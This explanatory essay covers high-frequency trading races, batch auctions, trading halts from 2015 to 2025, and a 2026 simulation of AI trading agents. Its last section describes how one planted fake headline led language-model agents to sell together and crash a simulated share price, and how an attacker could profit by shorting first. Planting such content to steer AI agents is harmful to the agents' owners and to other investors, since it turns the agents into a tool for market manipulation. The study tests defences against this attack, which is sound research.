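Nobody can repeat the count with public data. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines trades made within microseconds of each other on CME Group's exchange and treats races as the leading explanation. CME's public feed omits the failed attempts, which are needed to tell whether those trades were races.

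### The case for automated market making

Defenders of high-frequency trading reply, with good evidence, that automation has made trading cheaper. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes early studies which found that trading programs narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic markets lowered costs overall, though they say most of the improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

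Both claims can be true because they involve different comparisons. Investors pay less to trade in automated markets than in the human markets they replaced, and they would probably pay even less without the races. In the London data, a trade cost an investor a little over 3 basis points on average. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut this cost by 17%, or about half a basis point. They observed the races directly, but the 17% depends on a model of how market makers would respond. Budish had also helped propose a remedy before he worked on this study.

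A harder objection is that reform could widen spreads by driving away some racers that are also important market makers. Two of the six fastest firms had posted 31% of the offers that snipers hit, and took 22% themselves.

Recent evidence from China is also mixed. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the Shenzhen exchange in October and November 2025, when heavy traffic at the opening happened to delay order data by different amounts for different groups of shares. Where the data arrived sooner, orders typical of fast traders became more common, prices fluctuated more within each second, and people who had posted offers faced a greater risk of sniping. Prices also became slightly more accurate, and the effects on trading costs were mixed. Chinese investors can't resell shares on the day they buy them,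 which discourages market making, so speed probably does less good there than in London.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

A pause would only delay the next race, so reformers want to change the rule that rewards arriving first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price.

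In the earlier example, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to cancel its offer at 100.5p. If it didn't, the four snipers would have to outbid each other, pushing the price towards 105p. Speed would matter only for news that broke at the very end of an interval. If the market maker were 100 microseconds slower than the fastest sniper, its offers would be exposed to sniping for a thousandth of the time.

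An asymmetric speed bump is a smaller change. The exchange briefly delays orders that would hit an existing offer but lets cancellations through immediately, which gives the market maker a head start. TSX Alpha, an exchange in Toronto, introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds in September 2015, according to *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019). Eurex, a European derivatives exchange, began testing a similar delay on some share options in 2019 and by 2022 had extended it to all its share and index options. Eurex was evidently satisfied, but that does not show that investors gained, because a market maker could use the same head start to withdraw an offer that a pension fund was about to accept.

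Batch auctions have had no clean test on a whole stock market. Their use grew quickly in Europe after new trading rules took effect in 2018, but Markets Media reported that the EU's markets regulator thought much of the growth came from shares that had reached a legal limit on trading away from public view. In the United States, OneChronos (2026) runs batch auctions in S&P 500 shares alongside the ordinary exchanges. Exchanges have a reason to resist batch auctions because they earn money by selling fast connections and data. Budish, Lee and Shim, in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020), find a second prisoner's dilemma among the exchanges. The first exchange to end the races would win business, but once others copied it, they would all lose the income from selling speed.

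The clearest recent trial comes from cryptocurrency. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions in order of arrival, had a problem with traders sending many copies of the same transaction in the hope that one would get through first. In April 2025 it began to auction the right to a 200-millisecond head start, with each auction covering one minute. Capponi and Zhu compared the two months before the change with the two months after. After allowing for market conditions, they found that repeated transactions fell by roughly 36 to 44% and that the network's revenue from the auctions and failed transactions rose. A comparison with four other networks that had not changed their rules supported these findings.

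A change of rules can reduce the waste in a speed race without helping the people whose out-of-date offers the racers are chasing. On Arbitrum, the auction's winner can still snipe those offers, and the money it pays for its head start goes to the network.

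## Trading halts tested in 2015, 2016, 2020 and 2025

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker in May 2010, but the Flash Crash did not trigger it. The rule required the Dow to fall 10%, and the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sale of futures began. The five-second pause in Chicago covered only futures. Regulators later tightened the market-wide rule and added another for individual shares.

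### The two US rules

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close. According to the official guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a 7% fall stops all trading in shares for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day, whatever the time.

These numbers came from trial and error, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) shows. Exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day. They set the thresholds in index points, equal at first to falls of 12% and 19%. As the market rose, the same number of points came to represent a much smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds in January 1997, but on 27 October a fall of about 4.5% still stopped trading for half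 an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the market closed for the day.

SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low. The market had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and it showed little sign of running out of buyers in 1997. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998, but these were too high to trigger a halt in the 2010 crash, and the exchanges later adopted the present levels.

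The rule for individual shares, Limit Up-Limit Down, puts a moving band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For shares in large companies and many ETFs, the band is normally 5% either way, and for most others it is 10%. If the average is $25, a large company's share cannot trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the market doesn't move away from the edge of the band within 15 seconds, the share's main exchange stops trading in it for five minutes.

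The band follows a share's price down, so the share could lose 1% a minute for half an hour, a quarter of its value, without a pause. But the market-wide thresholds stay fixed all day, so a slow decline triggers them just as a sudden one does.

### 24 August 2015: halts without a reference price

Both rules were first seriously tested on a Monday morning after a sell-off in Asia. E-mini futures had already fallen 5%, the most their own rules allowed before the US market opened. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% down at 9:30 and was 7.8% down by 9:35, but by 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

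Other funds fared far worse. Market makers normally keep an ETF close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this they need a current price for every important holding, and that morning many prices were missing. The NYSE opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had started trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, according to the SEC staff note reprinted as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The rest could trade on other exchanges, but few traders could tell whether those prices were reliable.

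To open shares faster, the NYSE had also dropped its usual advance notices of likely opening prices. In a paper reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha, the fund manager BlackRock argued that many market makers stopped trading funds against the funds' holdings because they could no longer tell what those holdings were worth. They also feared that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades, as had happened in 2010.

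Funds then began to hit their price bands. There were 1,278 halts that day, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that is mostly ETFs. The affected products averaged more than three halts each. Each halt removed a price that traders could have used to value other assets.

The halts also slowed the recovery, because the bands limit rises as well as falls. InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* reported that the Guggenheim Equal Weight S&P 500 ETF traded below $50 while its holdings, by one analyst's estimate, never fell below $71. The fund was paused ten times. If the price can rise only 10% between pauses, it needs at least three pauses to get from $50 back to $71, or seven with a 5% band.

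NYSE Arca, the main exchange for most ETFs, required the auction at the end of each halt to set a price close to the last one before the halt, so the auction could not jump straight to a fair price that was far away. Another fund, which holds the less volatile shares in the S&P 500, had five halts in the first half hour. Three of the four gaps between them lasted 15 seconds, the longest a price may stay at the edge of its band before trading halts. The fund's price had evidently hit the band again as soon as trading reopened.

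The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered because the S&P 500 index used prices only from each stock's main exchange, so stocks that had not yet opened on the NYSE still counted at Friday's closing price. The index showed a fall of 5.2%, but at the latest prices from all exchanges, SPY's holdings were down 8%, past the 7% threshold.

BlackRock's Barbara Novick suggested afterwards that it might be better to halt the whole market when a large share of it is closed. BlackRock sells ETFs, so it had reason to blame the exchanges' rules, but her point is sound. A partial halt can be worse than a complete one because whatever is still trading loses its reference prices.

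But missing prices don't fully explain the swings. All the companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange opened on time, yet a popular fund that tracks them also swung wildly, and about 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. The SEC staff also found a surge of orders to sell at almost any price, while the amount on offer near the best price in exchange-traded funds was more than 90% below normal. A similar combination caused the damage in 2010, but in 2015 the halts made the damage harder to repair.

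Some of the losses again fell on people who were not watching the market. The financial adviser Theodore Feight told InvestmentNews (*SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 2016) that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. Their stop-loss orders, meant to limit losses to 15%, executed at losses of about 30%.

*Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's trade body, ICI, concluded that the halts had worked but the reopenings had not, because each exchange had its own way of restarting trading in a share. Later reforms fit this diagnosis. The index now uses prices from all exchanges, and a change described in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan* (2017) makes each pause last until the share's main exchange has reopened trading in it.

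### January 2016: two closures in four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, it took seven minutes to reach the second threshold. On 7 January it took one minute, DW reported, and trading ended for the day after about half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

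The design gave investors a reason to rush to sell. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who needed to sell that day had to do it immediately. The US rule leaves six points between its first two thresholds, and the second brings only another short pause. Something similar had happened in the US in 1997, when the second threshold was also close to the first and reaching it ended the day's trading.

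A spokesman for the regulator, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. His assessment seems fair, because Hong Kong's market, which the breaker did not cover, also fell 7% that week, while Shanghai fell 12% and Shenzhen 15%, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

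Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to higher volatility. They had only two halt days to study, both in the same bad week for the market. But the speed of the second fall on 7 January is hard to explain without the approaching closure, because little news can have arrived in one minute of trading.

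### March 2020: four halts in ten days

The US market-wide halt finally triggered as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The index reached the 7% threshold four times and never reached 13%.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

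The halts worked well mechanically, and the problems of 2015 did not recur. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Few of those stocks were already in individual pauses when the market-wide halts began: three on 9 March, one on 18 March and none on the other two days.

CME Group did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff listened to a conference call among the exchanges and then halted futures trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays.

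Futures could fall no more than 5% overnight. On three of the four days they were stuck at that limit before the opening, so nobody could tell from their price whether shares were about to open 7% down. CME Group later widened the limit to 7%. It also agreed to reopen futures five minutes before shares after a halt, so that share traders would have a price to go by.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did so "without causing harm", and prices fluctuated less once trading had settled down again. But exchanges and large trading firms wrote the group's report, which was about a rule the exchanges had adopted, and they had no similar day without a halt for comparison. On all four days, the index later fell below its level at the halt.

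Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, looked at the same days and found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. Chen suggested in an interview with Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Investors were reacting to bad news about a pandemic, which a fifteen-minute halt could not change. The index rose 6% on 17 March, when the Federal Reserve announced emergency lending and the government backed direct payments to households.

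### October 2025: forced sales without a common halt

Crypto exchanges had no common circuit breaker on 10 October 2025, when President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from its high that day, to just under $105,000.

Much of the selling was automatic. Traders on these exchanges often bet with borrowed money, and may put up $10 of their own to control $100 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would use up the $10, so before that point the exchange's software sells the position without asking the trader. This is called liquidation. Each sale lowers the price, which triggers more liquidations. An estimated 87% of the positions liquidated that day were bets on rising prices, according to *Inside the $19B Flash Crash* by insights4vc.

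FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains how two features of the exchanges made the crash worse. Some exchanges pooled everything in a customer's account as collateral. This is efficient in calm markets, but it meant that a fall in one weak coin could force the sale of sounder ones. Some trading screens also froze, so customers couldn't reduce their bets or move money in from elsewhere.

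When a trader's collateral doesn't cover a loss, the exchange draws on its insurance fund. Binance's fund paid out about $188 million. After that, many exchanges used automatic deleveraging, in which software closes the positions of traders on the winning side. Some of those traders were probably hedging. A person who owned coins and had bet on a fall to protect their value would have lost that protection halfway through the crash while still holding the coins.

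Most counts put the liquidations at about $19 billion within a day. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's account, gives $19.3 billion across at least 1.6 million accounts. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* gives only $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes. The lower figure looks incomplete, because a single exchange, Hyperliquid, accounted for more than $10 billion, according to CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade*.

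All these totals measure the size of the positions closed, which is much larger than the traders' losses. In the example above, a $100 liquidation costs the trader at most $10. SKrypto's description of $19.3 billion in "value destroyed" is therefore misleading.

Some prices were as absurd as those of 2010. The token ATOM briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*.

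Forced sales are among the clearest cascades in markets, so there is a good case that a pause would have helped. Customers could have added collateral, and buyers could have arrived before the software sold into an empty order book. But bitcoin trades around the clock on exchanges in many countries. If one exchange halts trading, the price keeps moving on the others, and the halted exchange cannot sell its customers' collateral as the collateral loses value. Someone has to bear that loss, perhaps the exchange's other customers.

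Jenna Wright says in *October’s crash shows crypto has come of age* that the market broadly passed the test because there was no repeat of the chain of failures seen in 2022. Wright works for LMAX Group, which runs trading venues. Survival of the exchanges is a low standard for a day when more than a million accounts were liquidated.

### Why an expected halt can speed up a fall

The rush to sell in China looked like a magnet effect, in which activity speeds towards a circuit breaker's threshold because people expect a halt. The best-known explanation, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), does not require anyone to panic. It starts from the fact that people holding shares cannot sell them during a halt.

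Their model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists borrow money to hold more shares. In ordinary trading, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. But an optimist with debts can't risk holding shares while the market is closed, because bad news could wipe out their value before trading resumes. So the optimists must sell shares to the pessimists to repay their loans before the market closes. The closing price is therefore the pessimists' valuation, even if they own little of the wealth.

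Suppose the optimists own 90% of the wealth and value a share at 100, while the pessimists value it at 90. The ordinary price is about 99, and the price at a halt is 90. As a rough sketch, simpler than the model's own equations, let the current price be an average of these two, weighted by the probability of a halt. If that probability is 20%, the price is 97.2. Now bad news lowers everyone's valuation by 1 and raises the probability of a halt to 40%:

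0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 89 = 94.4

The price has dropped by 2.8 on news that justified a drop of only 1. The larger drop brings the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt even more likely.

The example also shows why the effect is strongest when pessimists own little. If they owned half the wealth, the ordinary price would already be about 95 and could fall by only 5. Regulators who choose a threshold based on price movements from before the circuit breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trigger.

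In the 2017 paper's basic version, the market stays closed until the end of the day. That is much closer to China's second threshold than to a 15-minute pause, and a trader who expects to be out of the market for only a few minutes has far less reason to rush to sell before a halt.

Whether a halt leaves people better or worse off depends on why they trade. In the 2017 version, a halt reduces welfare because it stops people from sharing risk through trade. A retired couple who cannot afford a big loss, for example, may want to sell their shares to someone who can, and a halt prevents the sale. The 2024 version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues), also allows for a benefit. Some people trade because they are mistaken about what shares are worth, and they tend to lose by it. A halt can raise welfare overall if such speculation matters more than risk sharing,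 according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023).

### The evidence on the magnet effect

Market-wide halts are too rare to study directly, so Chen and colleagues used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the next threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, prices fluctuated more, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose, as the model predicts. But the market gets near a threshold only by falling a long way, and large falls are turbulent with or without a circuit breaker.

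Shorter halts are more common and seem to behave differently. In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) studied 3,271 brief interruptions on two European exchanges. Trading became calmer and less aggressive as prices approached the trigger, and prices began to recover before downward interruptions. The results were the same whether or not the exchange had published its limits, which is a useful comparison because traders can't rush precisely towards a threshold they don't know.

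March 2020 provides little evidence on whether prices are drawn towards halt thresholds, known as the magnet effect. Research by the exchanges' trade group, the WFE, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group adds that the index fell 12.2% on 16 March without being drawn to the 13% threshold, and that on 11 March it fell 6.1% and turned back. But the index had fallen by at least 6% on only five days since Limit Up-Limit Down began, and on four of them it went on to reach 7%. Five days in a single fortnight are too few to settle the question. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, too soon for a magnet effect in share trading.

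*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) finds the research inconsistent overall. Exchanges' rules differ, and many earlier studies used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the minutes before a halt.

These results best fit a pattern in which people rush to get out before a long closure but mostly don't before a short pause. If so, the Chinese and European results don't conflict. A European trader faced a brief interruption in one share, while a Chinese investor faced the whole market closing until the next day, at a threshold only two percentage points away.

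### When a halt helps

A halt is most useful when people are selling mainly because they expect others to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare this to a run on a bank. Each investor may be willing to hold the shares if everyone else does, but nobody wants to be the last to sell. A halt can stop such a run if it gives buyers time to arrive. It does much less when the sellers have good reasons to sell, as they did in March 2020.

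A price threshold cannot distinguish these cases. Chen recommends looking for direct signs of disorderly trading, and setting any price threshold wider in markets that are normally more volatile. China instead set its first threshold at 5%, narrower than the 7% used in the calmer US market.

In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (2019), Lera, Sornette and Ulmann propose triggering halts based on volatility, or how sharply prices fluctuate, and show in a model that this weakens the magnet effect. A slow fall to a given price would no longer halt trading, so investors would have less reason to fear that price. The researchers describe the proposal as a first step. It might not have prevented the halts of March 2020, since the four halt days were among the most volatile of the period.

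What happens during a halt also matters. Sifat and Mohamad summarise a 1992 proposal by the economist Ananth Madhavan that a market in trouble should switch from continuous trading to periodic auctions. Orders would still show what people were willing to pay, which would guide traders when normal trading resumed. Traders lacked that information in 2015, when some funds reopened for 15 seconds at a time.

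Any trigger also needs current data. On 24 August 2015, a volatility rule based on the same index could have failed just as the price rule did, because shares that had not opened would have appeared not to be moving.

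## A simulated market of AI trading agents

The selling program that set off the 2010 crash followed one fixed rule and read no news. In 2026 American brokers began letting customers hand their trading to AI agents, in which a language model reads prices and headlines and decides what to buy or sell. Someone can now try to move a share price by planting a story for these agents to read.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a market with several hundred AI trading agents to find out how they would behave together and which controls would prevent a crash. One fake headline was often enough to crash the price, and the trading pause that US exchanges apply to individual shares never began. Simple rules that stopped the agents themselves worked much better.

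### Agents with brokerage accounts

The broker Public began offering trading agents on 31 March 2026, and Robinhood, a larger rival, followed on 27 May, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe*. By September, Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade. That number does not measure how much money the agents control or how often they act without asking.

Professional firms seem more cautious. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

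People who build their own agents often copy published designs, so Wang and Saxena examined 15 of them. Fourteen read news, and 12 used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The most popular design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven designs came with code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

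None of it could place real orders either, so whoever connects such a design to a brokerage account has to add the limits as well. US rules already require brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to keep a kill switch. But a crash can consist entirely of orders to sell a few hundred shares that the customer already owns, and each of those orders would normally pass a credit check.

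### What the models did with one position

The researchers first measured how three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, traded a single position. Each model received 108 snapshots of a market and answered each one three times. The snapshots covered every combination of three companies, nine price changes over the previous five minutes (from −6% to +6%), two positions and two news conditions. The position was 300 shares, either newly bought or already down 3%. There was either no news or one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

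| Model | Sold after the headline | Behaviour without a headline |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 77% of cases | Did not trade |
| DeepSeek | 100% | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall, if the position was already losing |
| Gemini | 100% | Often bought after falls with a new position; sometimes sold if it was losing |

When a model sold, it sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. The results were much the same with different bad news and with a prompt imitating designs in which several analysts and a risk manager advise the trader.

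The researchers also tried four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. All three models sold everything every time they read it. Another was a 2013 tweet in which hackers used the Associated Press's account to falsely report an attack on the White House. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold after reading that tweet or a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, while Luna nearly always held its shares, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation.

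When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini often identified the hoax and sold in only 28% of cases. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96%. The model had evidently learned to recognize this particular hoax but not others like it, which is little protection because an attacker would write a new one.

### The simulated hour

The simulated market trades one share for an hour in steps of one second. The share is always worth $100. Other traders, called value traders, buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Sales therefore push the price down until the value traders are buying as fast as everyone else is selling:

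fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by about $2.50. In the simulation it fell 2.6%. A larger program that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes sells 733 a second, so the price should fall by about $9.20. In the simulation it fell 9.2%, close to the fall in the 2010 flash crash.

Besides these two programs, the researchers tested one other shock, the fake headline about the SEC, which by itself lowered the price by only 0.1%.

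Between 0 and 800 agents then joined the market, each managing 300 shares, worth $30,000, for one investor. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, the delay measured for TradingAgents, with the agents' turns spread across those four minutes. Agents bought or sold with the probabilities from the snapshots, which saved hundreds of thousands of model calls. The researchers ran every setting 50 times, using the same 50 sets of random noise, so differences between settings were not due to differences in noise. They counted a fall to $95 or lower, at least 5% below $100, as a flash crash.

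### One headline, several hundred sellers

When 100 DeepSeek agents were trading, the fake headline rarely crashed the market, doing so in only 2% of runs. Adding another 50 agents raised that figure to 30%, and doubling the original number raised it to 92%. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever of the three models the agents used.

Those 300 agents held 90,000 shares, fewer than the 120,000 that the market had absorbed from the smaller selling program, but they sold them within four minutes instead of ten. Speed does not explain the whole fall in price. With 400 agents, about 112,000 shares reach the market in four minutes, which should lower the price by less than $6, but the average fall was 9.6%. Much of the difference probably comes from bunching. The agents' orders arrive in blocks of 300 at irregular moments, and the simulation makes each trade move the price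 up to five times as far when the market is turbulent, as happened in 2010. With this feature switched off, 200 agents never caused a crash.

In one typical run with 400 agents, the price stayed at about $100 for four minutes after the headline, then fell to $91 and recovered within minutes. The agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping their shares. An attacker who had sold borrowed shares before posting the headline could have bought them back for less. The attacker would not need to hack any of the agents, because the agents' own orders would push the price down.

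Agents that sold when prices fell could cause a cascade without any attacker. The smaller selling program led to a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. In the 2010-sized crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, and 800 deepened it to 23.7%. Luna's agents, which ignored price changes, made no difference in either case, and Gemini's had a smaller effect than DeepSeek's because some of them bought.

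Faster decisions made this cascade worse because the agents were adding to the fall. When they decided every four minutes, many of their sales came near the end of the selling program. When they decided every minute, they sold sooner, on top of the program's own sales, and the fall reached 35.9%. Quicker decisions may be safer for a program that is trying to correct a price, since old information can destabilise it.

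The study measures losses only for the people who own the agents. The simulation includes no bystanders, such as a pension fund that has to sell on the afternoon of a crash or a saver with a standing order at a broker, so it cannot show how much a crash would cost them.

### The controls compared

The researchers then added the controls to the market. The table gives the average of the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents.

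| Control | Fake headline | Smaller selling program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US-style pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

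**The US-style pause** copies Limit Up-Limit Down, the rule for individual shares, with a 5% band. It never began in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, or in 1,500 runs with the real hoaxes. The band follows the five-minute average price, and the agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80, and the bottom of the band is $91.96. The share has lost 8% but is still just inside the band. If it had lost the same 8% in half a minute, the average would still be $99.60, and the price would have hit the bottom of the band at about $94.60.

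The rule limited the damage somewhat. It can keep the price from falling below the band even when no pause begins, which is probably why the average fall after the headline was 8.2% rather than 9.6%. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused twice per run, which removed roughly half of the extra fall the agents had caused. But the simulated share is thinly traded, and many such shares on US exchanges have a band of 10%, which would have been even less effective.

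A second-source rule lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it. The fake headline had no second source, so no agent acted on it. The rule did nothing about the two selling programs, because the agents were responding to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of the headline runs. Checking who published a story isn't enough either, because the real hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

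Hard limits in ordinary code capped each agent's position at 300 shares and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. In the 2010-sized crash, the limits removed the agents' effect because the agents had to stop before their sales could deepen the fall. The limits worked less well against the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything, and the market still crashed in 6% of those runs.

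A loss limit that looks prudent for one account can be disastrous when hundreds of accounts have the same one. The researchers also tried a stop-loss, which sells the shares at a 3% loss instead of stopping the agent. In 400 of 450 runs, the sales set each other off and the price fell by more than half. Real investors choose different levels, so the simulation probably exaggerates the collapse, but stop-loss orders did similar damage in 2010 and 2015.

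**The fast freeze** is a circuit breaker that applies only to the agents. If the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of a calm minute's price change, ordinary code blocks their new orders for ten minutes without calling the model. In this market that threshold is less than 25 cents on a $100 share, so the freeze starts long before a 5% band would be reached. It stopped most of the agents' headline sales before they reached the market, and it removed their effect on both selling programs.

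Such a sensitive trigger also causes false freezes. One agent's sale moves the price by 12 cents, so a few ordinary trades close together can start a freeze. In an hour with no shock, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered it 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the owners of the Gemini agents would be unable to trade for about 24 minutes of every calm hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut the false freezes to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the hard limits, the freeze still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

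A real market could have many more false halts than the simulation, whose random noise follows a bell curve. Real share prices make large one-minute moves far more often than a bell curve predicts. A halt this sensitive would be intolerable for a whole exchange, but it is more tolerable when it applies only to the agents, because everyone else can keep trading.

The effect of the freeze also depends on whom it stops, and in the simulation it mostly stops sellers. If market makers used the same rule, it would remove buyers at the worst moment, much as some firms' private pauses did in 2010.

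### Is this how a real market would behave?

The simulation's strongest assumption is that the share is always worth $100 and that the value traders never leave. Every fall in price is therefore a mistake that reverses itself, and anyone a freeze stops from selling is better off. In 2010 and 2015, by contrast, many of the usual buyers disappeared. A partial test of this assumption halved the number of value traders. The 2010-sized program then lowered the price by 18.4% on its own and by 31.6% with 400 agents, but the freeze and hard limits together still kept the fall close to 18.4%.

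Another test used true bad news that cut the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price roughly 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who had kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended almost exactly at the new value. This answers the worry that a freeze traps people in a falling share, at least when the bad news comes all at once. Investors could still lose by waiting if a company's news keeps getting worse.

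The number of agents needed to crash the market depends on how heavily the share trades. In the simulation, selling about $12 million over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, so the share trades less heavily than Apple or Microsoft. In markets two, five and ten times deeper, the number of agents needed rose roughly in proportion. At five times the depth, 1,500 agents crashed the market in every run after the headline. That is about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood, but each would need to hold $30,000 of the same share, and accounts with smaller holdings would have less effect. Small companies therefore look much more exposed than large ones.

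Real agents also act on different schedules. When each simulated agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline led to a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Splitting sales into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. These changes only raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash.

The simulated agents were simpler than real ones. They had recent prices, a description of their position and at most one headline, and could not look anything up. A model that can search the web might find that nobody else is reporting an SEC investigation. Luna's caution about two of the hoaxes shows that some models already recognise the need to check. Newer models may be better at it, and TradingAgents now uses GPT-6 Sol by default. But checking takes time, and an investor who waits to confirm bad news that turns out to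 be true sells later than those who don't wait.

Looking up probabilities in a table, by contrast, seems to have made little difference. When Luna instead made each decision afresh in the ten minutes after the headline, using the current simulated price, 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs, the same rate the table had predicted.

### Do the agents need to share a model?

To test whether using different models would help prevent such crashes, the researchers divided the agents equally among the three models. After the headline, 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs, and 400 crashed it in every run. Although companies on two continents had built the models separately, all three usually gave the same answer to the same bad news. Variety helped when the agents were responding to prices. The 2010-sized crash reached 12.8% with the mixed group, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek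 alone, because Luna's third of the agents didn't join in.

Giving agents different personalities had mixed results. The researchers told each agent to act as a long-term saver, value investor, retiree, day trader or momentum trader, who buys what is rising and sells what is falling. With 200 DeepSeek agents, crashes after the headline fell from 92% of runs to 4%, because the savers and value investors kept their holdings. With 400, every run still crashed. The smaller selling program had never led to a crash when 400 Luna agents shared a single prompt, but with the five personalities it did every time, because of the momentum traders.

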